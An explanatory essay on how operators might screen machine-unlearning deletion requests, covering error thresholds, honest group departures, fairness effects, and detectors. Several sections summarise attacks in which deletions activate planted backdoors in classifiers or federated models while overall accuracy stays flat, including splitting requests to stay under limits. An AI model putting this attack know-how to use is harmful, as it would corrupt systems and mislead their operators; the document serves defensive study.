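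Enlarging the held-out set reduces the standard error slowly. If the two versions still differ on 2% of items, the operator needs 40,000 items to halve it. Estimates for small classes are less precise. For a class with 100 held-out items, ten of which change, the standard error is about 3.2 points, and the smallest harm detectable 90% of the time is roughly 11 points. The 52-point difference for apples would be obvious, but a 5-point loss in one class would usually go unnoticed.

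So far the calculation covers only the choice of test items. Training and unlearning also involve chance, so two copies can differ by more than 0.51 points even if neither removal was harmful. The random removals measure this variation. Suppose 20 of them change accuracy by an average of −0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Because 20 results give only a rough estimate of the spread, the multiplier for a 1% false positive rate rises from 2.33 to about 2.6. The threshold becomes −0.05 − 2.6 × 0.25, or −0.70 points. To be detected about 90% of the time, a removal must then lower accuracy by roughly 1 point, which is 100 more errors in 10,000 answers and about twice the earlier figure.

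Random removals also correct for a starting model that scored well partly by chance. If the operator originally trained several models and kept the best, most retrained copies will score lower than that model, whatever data the operator removes. This affects the request and the random removals equally, because every deviation subtracts the same g(before).

### How the unlearning method changes the result

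A trial removal measures the combined effect of the request and the unlearning method. Jasiorski and colleagues tried two approximate methods alongside full retraining. Fisher unlearning, in the simplified form used for large networks, adds random noise to each of the model's weights, adjusted by an estimate of how much the predictions depend on that weight. Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted records shifted the weights during training and reverses the shift.

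Retraining after random deletions barely reduced accuracy. Deleting a random 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data with Fisher unlearning, however, reduced accuracy from about 95% to 10%, the level of random guessing, and changing the settings did not help. With influence unlearning, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 16% to 94%, depending largely on the settings. A screening rule that rejects any deletion that lowers accuracy by more than a fixed limit of, say, 2 points would therefore approve nearly all random deletions carried out by retraining and reject all those carried out by Fisher unlearning.

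The differences remained when the researchers removed only 25 images. The figures below show test accuracy, averaged over five runs for the two approximate methods. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and AFHQ contains animal faces.

| Images removed | Before removal | Retraining | Fisher | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 25 sevens | 99.0% | 98.9% | 84.3% | 90.9% |
| MNIST: 25 images with the worst output scores | 99.0% | 98.7% | 82.4% | 10.9% |
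| CIFAR-10: 25 deer | 91.5% | 91.0% | 61.7% | 80.3% |
| AFHQ: 25 wild animals | 99.3% | 99.4% | 95.9% | 91.3% |

In the second row, the researchers used the model's output scores to pick the images. Retraining without them lowered performance by 0.3 points, but influence unlearning lowered it by 88 points, far more than for the 25 sevens. The damage therefore came from the combination of the request and the method. An attacker who knows which method the operator uses could look for requests that cause similar damage with it.

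The operator can separate the two effects by writing the deviation as a sum:

g(after) − g(before) = [g(retrained) − g(before)] + [g(after) − g(retrained)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing the data, and the second is the error that the approximate method adds. For the selected MNIST images, they are −0.3 and −87.8 points. If a request fails the check under an approximate method, the operator can retrain without the forget set before blaming the requester. If the retrained model performs normally, the operator can release it and fulfil the request in full. Retraining takes the computation that the approximate method was meant to save.

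A method that gives erratic results can also make the check useless. In the five Fisher runs that removed the deer images, accuracy averaged 61.7%, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations below that average would be below zero, so no request could fail. Influence unlearning had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points on the same task. A check built on those runs could detect very small further drops in accuracy, even though the method had already lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

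Many operators would repair the model before releasing it, usually by training it a little more on the retain set. In Jasiorski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, three more passes through the remaining data, with similar replacement images added in most versions, brought the accuracy of a model damaged by Fisher unlearning back to between 90.4% and 91.4%, about the same as the retrained model. Repair worked less well after influence unlearning of the selected MNIST images, where five more passes brought accuracy to between 80% and 93%, depending on the replacement images. An operator that plans to repair the model should also repair the copy before scoring it, and do the same for every random removal. Otherwise it may hold a request because of damage that the repair would have undone.

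## Honest requests that cause large changes

An operator that calibrates its check on random removals will hold any request whose effect falls well outside the range those removals usually produce. Treating such a request as suspicious assumes that honest requests resemble random selections. Most unlearning research makes the same assumption, as Cianfarani and Cohen point out, because researchers usually test a method by removing records drawn at random. But people choose whether to request removal, and many may ask at once for the same reason.

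### Why people leave together

After the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, just under two million people, about 15% of its customers, asked it to delete their data (Raywood, *Almost Two Million Contact 23andMe Over Genetic Data*). California's attorney general had reminded about 1.7 million customers in the state of their right to do so, according to the broadcaster KQED. Thousands of people then went to the company's website, but *23andMe says issue with customers being unable to delete their data* (Woodrow, 2025) reports that technical problems prevented some of them from deleting anything. These customers wanted their records removed from a database rather than a trained model, but a similar event could bring as many honest requests to a company that had trained a model on its customers' data.

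A privacy failure could prompt a smaller wave of deletion requests. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which security researchers publish an attack that identifies some of the people in a model's training data, giving those people a reason to request deletion that others don't have. Existing erasure requests are also unevenly distributed. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which 44.4% of requests involving news websites concerned professional wrongdoing or crimes, and another in which wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to make requests.

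Some groups withdraw their data because they want to affect the model. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes data strikes, in which people withhold or delete data to reduce what a company can use for its technology. Strikers might try to make a service's film recommendations worse in only one genre. Strikes by deletion rely on laws such as the GDPR, and their success depends on how well regulators can force companies to retrain or delete their models.

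Strikers who request deletion of their data do intend to lower the model's performance, so the check would identify their aim correctly. But they may be openly using a legal right to gain bargaining power, which is very different from activating a hidden backdoor. The operator also has a stake in the dispute, and holding unusually damaging requests would mean holding the most effective strikes.

### Adaptive and collective requesters

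Cianfarani and Cohen represent everyone who asks for deletion as a single "requester" who decides whose record goes next. An adaptive requester can choose each deletion after seeing how earlier ones changed the model. A nonadaptive requester fixes the whole order at the start, knowing only the original data and model.

In one example, Alice tries a new language model and sees no reason to ask for deletion. After several weeks of updates, the model begins to reproduce her personal information, and she asks for its removal. In Bob's case, the developer accepts deletion requests during a trial period, processes them all together and then publishes the model's weights. The model reproduces Bob's information only after those deletions, when he can no longer request its removal.

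Alice's situation is realistic because removing some people's data can reduce other people's privacy. Cianfarani and Cohen cite experiments by Carlini and colleagues in which removing the records most vulnerable to membership inference made other records more vulnerable. Honest deletion requests can therefore give other people a reason to request deletion too.

The second property is collectivity. When requesters act individually, each person's priority depends only on their own record and the model versions released so far, as with participants in a medical study who do not know one another. Collective requesters can also use knowledge of the full training set, as members of the romance authors' guild might after sharing information.

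To find out how much these properties can add, Cianfarani and Cohen analyse a deliberately simple learning problem. The population consists of separate groups, and everyone in a group has the same label, either 0 or 1. Knowing one group's label reveals nothing about another's. A model with at least one training record from a group answers correctly for the whole group. For any group missing from its training data, it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. If group i makes up a share pᵢ of the population, the model's expected error is therefore

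error = ½ × (the sum of pᵢ over all missing groups).

Deleting a record has no effect unless it is the last one left in its group. A requester who wants to do the most damage with k deletions must therefore choose which groups to remove completely. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Here a group's value is its share of the population, its weight is its number of training records, and the capacity is k.

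Suppose there are two groups, each half of the population, and the requester can delete half the expected number of training records. In a large dataset, each group has about a 50% chance of being small enough to remove completely. A collective requester knows which group is smaller and fails only if both are too large, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. An individual requester has to guess and succeeds with probability 1/2. Removing a group raises the error from 0 to 25%, so the expected increase is 18.75 points for the collective requester, 1.5 times the 12.5 points for the individual.

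Adaptivity adds less damage in the cases found. With three groups, an individual requester can remove one group, see how many deletions that took, and choose the next group accordingly. A computer search over group sizes found a case where this increased the expected damage by about 6%. For the best collective requester, adaptivity adds nothing if the operator retrains, because that requester knows all the data and can work out the most damaging set of k records in advance.

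Both 1.5 and 1.06 are lower bounds on the largest possible advantage, and Cianfarani and Cohen do not establish upper bounds. They also compare requesters trying to do harm, so they do not estimate the effect of a typical honest group.

### The fifth person to ask

The same learning problem shows how an honest person can fail the check. Suppose only five people in a training set of 250 records belong to a group that makes up 2% of the population. The first four can leave without changing any of the model's answers. When the fifth leaves, the model has to guess for the whole group, and its overall error rises by 1 percentage point. A check with the 0.70-point threshold calculated earlier would pass the first four requests and hold the fifth.

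The five people contributed equivalent records and made the same request, so the check flags whoever asks last. The Shapley value, which averages each person's effect over every possible order, would give each of them 0.2 points, well below the threshold. An operator might compare the model with a much older version to catch an attacker who splits a harmful removal into small requests. That comparison would not clear the fifth person either, because five honest departures would produce the same accumulated loss as a split attack.

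Similar records also substitute for each other in real models, though rarely this neatly, because a model can learn about one group from records of another. *FUNU* (2025) argues that if a record has similar neighbours in the remaining data, unlearning it produces a model indistinguishable from the old one, and proposes skipping such removals to save computation. In the example, the model keeps what it learned about the group until the fifth record is removed, so holding the fifth request also preserves information that the first four people may have hoped to remove.

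When an operator holds a request, the person who made it may also have the most to lose from waiting. Models tend to memorise rare records more strongly than common ones, and Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested whether this makes rare records harder to unlearn. One of their datasets contained emails from the company Enron, in which the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the Allentown code 484 appears once. They took emails containing phone numbers, changed only the area code to the rarest one, and compared how much the model revealed about the original and altered emails after unlearning. Across six unlearning methods and three datasets, some with other kinds of personal information, the rare versions leaked at least 20% more in most cases.

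### Which requests did the damage in practice

Cianfarani and Cohen also tested different orders of deletion on CIFAR-10. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 randomly chosen images, then removed 9,000 of them in nine rounds of 1,000, retraining each time. They repeated the experiment four times and averaged the results.

Random deletions left the model with 83.2% accuracy. Deleting the images in order of estimated value, most valuable first, left it with 81.6%. When the researchers recalculated the values after every round, accuracy fell to 62.7%.

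Honest people could also produce the value order. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that people whose data matters most to a model may feel they deserve compensation, and so be more likely to withdraw it. They also simulated two deletion orders based on privacy motives. In one, the people whose data the model classified most confidently left first, as they might if they did not want the model to produce correct information about them. In the other, the people whose records a membership inference attack could most easily detect left first. Both privacy-based orders did about as much damage as random deletion, even when the researchers updated the orders after each round.

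These results give the check some support. Random removals may be a reasonable guide to the effect of requests from people who act alone for privacy reasons. Nobody is likely to produce the 62.7% order by accident, because it requires knowing the whole training set and recalculating after each round. However, the experiment did not include similar people leaving together, and the simple learning problem suggests that honest requests will look most unusual in that case.

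The fall from 81.6% to 62.7% does not contradict the proof that adaptivity gives the best collective requester no advantage, because ranking records by value is only a rule of thumb. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that the fixed ranking is not always optimal. One likely weakness is that similar records share credit, as the five people do at 0.2 points each. Once some of these records are removed, the others become more valuable, and only recalculating the values captures this change.

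The unlearning method also changed the results. SCRUB, an approximate method, trains the model to imitate its earlier version on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set. With SCRUB, accuracy rose after the first round, probably because it involves extra training, and then fell only slightly or not at all. Deleting data in the fixed value order had done no visible damage after 9,000 deletions. Deleting in the recalculated order began to do more harm after about 3,000, though still far less than with retraining. The same requests could therefore pass a check that uses SCRUB and fail one that uses retraining. Accuracy alone cannot show whether SCRUB repaired the model well or left some of the deleted data's influence in place. Cianfarani and Cohen used one dataset and one type of network, and describe their results as a proof of concept.

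### Minority groups and whole classes

De Min and colleagues tested what happens when members of one group leave together by retraining image classifiers without a randomly chosen half of that group's training images. They used three datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the model classified by whether the person had blond hair. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, and FairFace contains faces, which the model classified by age.

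| Group that lost half its images | Overall accuracy | Group's accuracy | Group's accuracy with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond men | 95.9% → 95.9% | 40.6% → 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 87.7% → 86.5% | 56.6% → 49.4% | 51.6% |
| FairFace: African Americans aged 20–29 | 57.2% → 56.5% | 71.2% → 58.7% | 69.6% |

The effect depends heavily on the group's size. When the researchers removed 90% of the blond men, the group's share of the CelebA training data fell from 0.8% to 0.1%, and accuracy on blond men dropped by about 20 points. Removing 90% of the non-blonde women reduced that group's share from 44% to 7% but had little effect on accuracy for the group.

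An operator that measures only overall accuracy would see nothing unusual in the CelebA removal. To catch targeted damage, it should measure accuracy on the worst-affected group, but it will then hold requests from small groups more often than equally large requests from everyone else.

The operator could instead use random removals *from the same group* as the baseline, as with the apple images. De Min and colleagues' removals would then look ordinary, because they were random selections from one group. But this baseline would also allow the operator to release a model that works much worse for the group's remaining members.

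Retraining can also introduce a bias that accuracy does not reveal. Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (*Unlearning Under Imbalance*, 2026) trained models to answer questions about pictures of fictitious people. They then retrained one model without half of the men whose profiles gave them right-wing views. On unfamiliar faces, the gap between men and women in how often the model predicted right-wing views grew from 4.25 to 30.42 points, while accuracy on the retained data stayed at about 67%. All nine approximate methods left a smaller gap than retraining, but most also removed less of the requested information.

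Earlier studies of tabular data found smaller effects. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) deleted data from privileged and unprivileged groups separately and found only small changes in fairness after retraining, possibly because the groups' records followed similar patterns and the remaining data could make up for what was deleted. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also simulated deletions from only the minority or only the majority, and introduced an unlearning method that preserves fairness. An operator cannot assume that every minority request will cause a large change, so it has to measure the effect on its own model.

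Removing a whole class produces a large change almost by definition. Suppose one photographer supplied every training picture of one species for a ten-species bird classifier, and withdraws them all. If the model was 90% accurate on each species and the held-out set contains equal numbers of each, retraining lowers overall accuracy by about 9 points, because the new model never learns to identify that species. De Min and colleagues note that class unlearning aims for zero accuracy on the removed class. The operator could leave removed classes out of the comparison, but then someone could remove a whole family of malware from a malware detector's training data without failing the check.

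The errors can also extend beyond the removed class. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna (2026) made versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, forget the category "young female". The models then tended to label those faces "old female". Haruna used prompt-based methods and a "refusal vector" instead of retraining, so the pattern may differ when an operator removes particular training records.

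### How many flags would be correct

Even if honest requests did behave like random selections, most flags would be wrong when attacks are rare. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its check catches 90% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The check flags 9 harmful requests and about 500 of the 9,990 honest ones. Only 9 of the 509 flags, or 1.8%, are correct, although this is about 18 times the 0.1% rate of harmful requests overall.

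A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests. If the effects of honest and harmful requests follow normal distributions with the same spread, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% also cuts detection from 90% to about 43%. The operator would then flag about 10 honest requests and 4 of the 10 harmful ones. Setting this threshold by ranking each request against random removals would require 999 random removals.

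The check may also flag honest requests from small groups more often than others. Suppose members of small groups make a tenth of honest requests, and the check flags 30% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 honest requests, it then flags about 300 from small groups and 450 from everyone else. Small groups therefore receive 40% of the false flags, and the share of all flags that are correct falls to 1.2%.

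### Using a flag to start a review

Supporters of screening can reply that an operator could treat a flag as a reason to look more closely before releasing a changed model, rather than as a sign of guilt. A reviewer could find out whether a bankruptcy or a published privacy attack explains a sudden wave of requests.

If an honest removal harms the model, the operator may be able to complete it and then repair the model. De Min and colleagues' reweighting method samples the remaining records of the group that lost data more often during training, so that the group keeps its original weight. If a group's share falls from 2% to 1%, each remaining record counts about twice as much. This restored most of the lost accuracy on CelebA and FairFace but less on Waterbirds, probably because the model overfitted to the few images left. The method also requires the operator to know which group each record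 belongs to. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest collecting new data similar to what was deleted.

A reviewer would still have to tell honest requests from harmful ones, even though the authors' guild and a saboteur could submit the same list of books. At half an hour each, 509 reviews would take about 255 hours, and 500 of the requests would be honest. A reviewer who almost never sees an attack may start approving requests out of habit.

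Honest people whose records matter most to the model wait longest, even if nobody accuses them of anything. A reviewer may find that the fifth person in the example is honest but that removing their record will still make the model worse. Reweighting cannot help, because no records from the group would remain. Unless the operator can find new members of the group willing to contribute data, it has to release the worse model or keep the record, and the law may not allow it to keep the record.

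## Harmful removals that leave overall accuracy unchanged

When the fifth person in the earlier example left, overall accuracy fell by a percentage point, and the check would have held the request. But a request that releases a hidden backdoor may change accuracy by only a few hundredths of a point, well within the range of changes that random removals cause.

### Releasing a backdoor by deletion

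Suppose an attacker contributes photographs to the skin-mark company's training data, all showing a small sticker. Some are poisoned records, in which suspicious marks are labeled "harmless". The others are masking samples, which are labeled correctly. A model trained on both learns that the sticker is a poor predictor of the label. If the operator deletes the masking samples and retrains, stickers remain only in the poisoned records, and the model learns to call a mark harmless whenever the photograph shows a sticker. It still learns to judge ordinary photographs from the thousands of other records, so its accuracy on held-out photographs without a sticker should not fall.

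In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, which they call BAU. They retrained image classifiers from scratch without the masking samples, which amounted to less than 2% of the clean training data. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Attack success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.83% → 98.80% | 4.84% → 93.92% |
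| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.25% → 90.09% | 1.90% → 88.95% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 96.07% → 96.20% | 5.09% → 78.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.83% → 86.95% | 0.45% → 77.66% |

The MNIST change of 0.03 points amounts to 3 more errors on 10,000 test images. At 98.8% accuracy, the standard error on that many images is √(0.988 × 0.012 / 10,000), or about 0.11 points, nearly four times the change. An image-by-image comparison would still have a standard error of 0.07 points if just 50 images were classified correctly by one model and incorrectly by the other. Accuracy also varied between 98.70% and 98.84% during the deletions, with no clear trend.

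A larger test set would not solve the problem, because the operator would only measure an ordinary fluctuation more precisely. On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, accuracy went up, so a check for drops in accuracy could not have stopped the request at any threshold. Accuracy by class, accuracy on the worst-affected group and average loss would probably not reveal the backdoor either, because the operator would calculate all of them from images without the trigger.

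Among later studies of masking samples, *UBA-Inf* considers cloud-hosted models, *ReVeil* (2025) describes an attacker who needs access only to their own data, and *BadFU* (2025) extends the attack to federated learning. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that such attacks can work even when every planted record has a correct label. It also shows that approximate unlearning of random clean records lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 7.4 points, comparable to the 10.1 points for the masking samples. The 2.7-point difference might still be detectable if random removals gave consistent results, but a fixed limit of, say, 5 points would reject both kinds of removal.

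### Removals aimed at one input

An attacker may want the model to misclassify only one image. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) gives the example of a social media platform that uses a model to filter out inappropriate images. An attacker prepares the model to pass one damaging picture of a politician as safe, then, shortly before an election, requests the deletion that triggers the error.

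Even if the target image were in a held-out set of 10,000 images, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. In one experiment, Di and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate animals from machines in CIFAR-10. Deleting the masking samples and retraining changed average accuracy by at most 0.04 points. Depending on the setting, the retrained model gave the target image the label the attacker wanted in 70% to 100% of trials, although the masking samples had not always prevented this error before they were deleted.

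The planted images looked almost identical to ordinary ones and had plausible labels, so a person inspecting the forget set would probably see nothing wrong. The attack was easier to notice on two smaller datasets, where the attacker had to alter about 13% of the training data and accuracy varied by up to 7%. Di and colleagues acknowledge that later research found defences against their poisoning method, and an operator might apply these defences to the data before training.

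Zhang and colleagues also tested a single-input version of BAU. Deleting at most 15 masking samples raised the attack success rate, measured on the target image and 50 slightly altered copies, from 0% to 100% on all four datasets. Accuracy fell by 0.44 points on Fashion-MNIST and changed by less than 0.2 points on the other three.

Testing the model on the list of especially important inputs described earlier would reveal this kind of harm only if the list included the target. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* describes attacks in which the attacker can choose the target after training, which makes it even harder to draw up such a list in advance.

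The operator could instead look for records with an unusual influence on the model. Qian, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, studied requests that target a few chosen test images by altering training records rather than deleting them. After the operator carries out a request, their defence calculates each record's gradient and unlearns records whose gradients differ from those of others in the same class. This cut the attack success rate from 52.5–100% to 0–5%.

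The defence raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points with SISA, which trains sub-models on separate parts of the data. With two approximate methods on a small dataset of dogs and fish, it lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the requests covered 4% of the training data. An unusual gradient may also come from a rare but honest record, so the defence could remove some of the few records from which the model learns about a small group. Qian and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not accuracy for such groups.

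### Backdoors without planted records

With approximate unlearning, an attacker may not need to plant poisoned records. In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who contributes only ordinary records and later chooses which of them to delete. They compared these deletions with random ones of the same size, a comparison also used in trial removals to judge requests.

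When the attacker had supplied a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, the chosen deletions gave an attack success rate of 58% to 72%, versus about 2% for random deletions. Under three approximate unlearning methods, accuracy was 2.2, 0.8 and 0.7 points lower than after random deletions. If accuracy after random deletions varied as much as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the check would almost always hold the request under the first method, and would hold it about 73% and 58% of the time under the other two.

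Attackers who supplied more of the training data could do more harm, but they also reduced overall accuracy more. When the attacker had supplied half the data, the attack success rate was 81% to 92%, and accuracy was 3 to 9 points lower than after random deletions. Liu and colleagues consider a loss of less than 10% acceptable in practice, but a check calibrated on random removals would be much stricter, so measuring overall accuracy gives some protection against this attack.

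Harmful requests remain dangerous when the operator combines several requests into one update. In a test where the attacker had supplied 40% of the data, the attack success rate stayed at about 75% even when honest requests made up 60% of the deleted records. Combining requests would also make it harder for the operator to tell which one had caused the damage.

### Checking against a fixed earlier model

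The BAU attacker can request the deletions in batches. Zhang and colleagues removed the masking samples in ten equal batches and retrained after each one. On average across the four datasets, the first half of the deletions raised the attack success rate by 9.61 points and the second half raised it by 71.97. Masking samples can substitute for one another, like the five people's records in the earlier example, so removing some has little effect while enough remain.

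Suppose the operator could measure the attack success rate directly and held any request that raised it by more than 5 points. On MNIST, the first five batches would pass, because none raised it by more than 4.2 points. The operator would hold the sixth, which raised it by 13 points. But an attacker could stay under the limit by making smaller requests. The most harmful batch raised the rate by 22.3 points, so a tenth of it would add about 2.2 points if the increase were spread evenly across the batch. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* studies attackers who plan a whole series of requests in this way.

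The operator can counter this with a cumulative check, which measures g(θᵗ) − g(θ⁰), the change from a fixed older model θ⁰ to each new version θᵗ. With the same 5-point limit, it would stop the MNIST attack by the third batch, when the attack success rate had risen by 7.9 points in total. Splitting the requests further would not help the attacker, because the small increases would still add up.

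Honest deletion requests also have a cumulative effect, so the operator has to compare the total change in performance with the effect of removing a random set of the same size from the original training data. If the operator has added new data since θ⁰, it should exclude that data from the comparison, because an improvement from the new data could hide a loss from the deletions. It also has to decide how long to keep θ⁰ as the reference. If it switches to a newer reference model every year, an attacker can spread requests over several years to keep the change measured against each reference small.

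The comparison is useful only if g measures the harm. On MNIST, even the cumulative change in accuracy is only −0.03 points. The operator would need a metric closer to the attack success rate, which it can't calculate without knowing the trigger.

One option is to scan the model for hidden triggers with Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest pattern that makes a model give a particular answer to almost any image. If the pattern for one answer is much smaller than the others, the model may have a backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues scanned models that still contained the masking samples, the average score was 1.06, well below the warning level of 2. A second method, Randomized Channel Shuffling, had an average AUROC of 0.469, slightly worse than chance.

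A clean scan of θ⁰ therefore does not guarantee safety. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing scans can still work later, because the deletions gradually turn the model into an ordinary backdoored one. They did not report testing this, and the operator would have to repeat the scan after every removal, which takes a lot of computation. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which the attacker uses unlearning to erase a working backdoor. Scanning only the latest version would then miss a backdoor that had already done harm, so the operator would need to keep earlier versions and a log of deletions.

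The operator could also test the copy on the records it has removed. BAU's masking samples contain the trigger, so once enough of them are gone, the copy will probably give the attacker's answer for most of the latest batch. A retrained model usually still classifies ordinary removed records correctly, so many errors on them would be a warning sign, especially if the copy gives the same wrong answer each time. Zhang and colleagues did not test this idea, and it would produce some false alarms, such as when the photographer in the earlier example withdrew every picture of one bird species.

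The warning might also come too late. If the operator noticed the MNIST attack only at the ninth batch and refused the last two, the attack success rate would remain at 58.9%. Returning to the earlier model would restore data that the operator had agreed to delete, including data from honest requesters. If the operator knows who supplied each record, it may do better to retrain without any of the attacker's data. This removes both the poisoned records and the masking samples, and fully meets the deletion request. It fails if the attacker supplied them under different names.

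### Two detectors that examine the records

Zhang and colleagues' own detectors instead examine the requested records before any retraining. The first uses the uncertainty score described earlier, 1 minus the sum of the p_c² (Gini impurity), which does not depend on the record's label. If the model has learned a masking sample well enough to classify it confidently, the score will be low and the detector will miss it.

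The second detector is for operators that use SISA. Each sub-model s gives the correct category a probability p_s, and the detector calculates how much these probabilities vary:

disagreement = the standard deviation of p₁, p₂, …, p_S,

where S is the number of sub-models. Zhang and colleagues call this score "similarity", although a higher value means that the sub-models agree less. Suppose five sub-models give the correct answer for an ordinary photograph probabilities of 95%, 90%, 92%, 88% and 90%. The standard deviation is about 0.02. For a masking sample, the sub-model trained on it might give 95% while the others give 30%, 40%, 35% and 30%, for a standard deviation of about 0.25.

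The table shows the AUROC of each detector before any deletions.

| Detector and attack | Sub-models | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, single input | 1 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uncertainty, single input | 5 | 0.964 | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.840 |
| Uncertainty, trigger | 1 | 0.836 | 0.767 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Uncertainty, trigger | 5 | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.645 | 0.789 |
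| Disagreement, trigger | 3 | 0.883 | 0.858 | 0.809 | 0.856 |
| Disagreement, trigger | 5 | 0.853 | 0.837 | 0.763 | 0.820 |
| Disagreement, trigger | 9 | 0.829 | 0.813 | 0.698 | 0.755 |

The uncertainty score works best against the single-input attack, which is the hardest to detect from overall accuracy. Against the trigger attack, its average AUROC falls from 0.84 with one model to 0.70 with five sub-models. Disagreement works better than uncertainty with five sub-models. Its AUROC averages 0.812 across three, five, seven and nine sub-models, but falls from 0.85 with three to 0.77 with nine, because each sub-model has less training data and its answers for clean records become less stable.

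Splitting the data among more sub-models makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to plant more records to get the same result. It also weakens both detectors and makes the model less accurate. With nine sub-models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly 9 points lower than with a single model.

Both detectors assume the forget set contains something unusual. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and P., 2025) describes an attack in which the deleted records are clean, so scoring them may reveal nothing. Zhao and colleagues point out that this attack removes records the attacker did not contribute. An operator who checks who supplied each record might therefore stop the attack without a detector.

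Limited searches found no detector from 2025 or 2026 designed specifically to screen removal requests, though one may exist. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends verifying who is making a request and what it covers, then testing the model after the update.

Zhang and colleagues tested their detectors on equal numbers of masking samples and randomly chosen clean records. The random choice leaves out the honest requests that the detectors are most likely to wrongly flag, although the equal numbers do not distort the AUROC. A blurred photograph, a borderline skin mark or a record from a small group could also make the model uncertain or its sub-models disagree.

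This matters even more when the operator judges a whole request. Suppose scores for clean records and masking samples follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.84. A threshold that flags 5% of clean records then catches only about 41% of masking samples. Averaging the scores of ten independent records can catch more than 99% of malicious requests at the same false positive rate. But the records in an honest request are often not independent. If one clinic's camera produces blurred photographs, most of its records may score highly, and averaging will make a false alarm more likely.

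## Screening when the server cannot see the data

Scoring a forget set record by record requires access to the records. In federated learning, the organisation that runs the model never receives them. Suppose ten clinics want to train a shared skin-mark model but cannot pool their photographs. A central server sends the current model to every clinic. Each clinic trains it on its own photographs and sends back an update describing how the model's weights should change. The server combines the updates, often by averaging them, and sends out the new model for another round.

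When a clinic wants to remove some photographs, it can retrain its local model without them and send the result to the server, which corrects the shared model. Methods such as FedEraser save computation by reusing updates stored during the original training.

### What remains of the check

The server cannot compare the forget set with the training data, because it has neither. It also cannot remove random sets of records to learn how much an ordinary removal changes the model. It could ask the clinics to simulate such removals, but it would have to trust their results.

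Cryptographic commitments like those described earlier could show that a deleted record was in a clinic's training data, but the server would also need proof that the clinic had computed its update from that record alone.

Without such proofs, the server has only the updates and the shared model, which it can test on any labelled examples it has. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) points out that the clinics also find it difficult to verify that the model has lost the influence of their data.

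### Changing one customer's credit rating

*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes competing banks that jointly train a credit-rating model. One bank wants the model to give another bank's customer a low rating, so it asks the server to unlearn altered versions of its own records. The alterations make the model lose more information relevant to that customer than it would if the unaltered records were removed. An operator with the original records could unlearn those instead, but the federated server receives only the resulting update.

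In the main experiments, two malicious clients made requests covering 0.3% of the data. The Purchase dataset contains shopping records. The last column shows the results of a defence that shrinks unusually large updates to a tenth of their size.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Attack success rate | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 87.71% → 87.72% | 91.2% | 35% |
| MNIST | 97.18% → 97.03% | 83.7% | 15% |
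| CIFAR-10 | 82.29% → 81.50% | 92.5% | 58% |

The first two columns of results are averages over two unlearning methods and four ways of combining updates. The Purchase average combines accuracies of about 94% under one unlearning method and 81% under the other, but accuracy changed by no more than 0.5 points in any of the eight combinations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.1 points in one combination, which a well-calibrated check might detect.

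Three of the four ways of combining updates were meant to limit the influence of unusual clients. One of them, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. The attack still succeeded at least 75% of the time in every combination. It succeeded less often when the clients' data differed, with average success rates of 70% on Purchase, 49% on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10.

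### Shrinking the largest updates

Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious clients generally sent larger updates than honest ones in the early rounds. Their defence has three steps:

1. Measure each client's update by adding up the lengths of its gradients. A gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values.
2. Compare the totals across clients and flag the unusually large ones.
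3. Multiply each flagged update by a factor λ, such as 0.1 or 0.5, before combining it with the others.

The paper's description of the second step is ambiguous. It names the interquartile range method, which normally flags values above

Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1),

where a quarter of the values lie below Q1 and a quarter lie above Q3. But it also says that updates larger than the upper quartile, Q3, can count as malicious. That rule would flag about a quarter of the clients in every round, even if all of them were honest.

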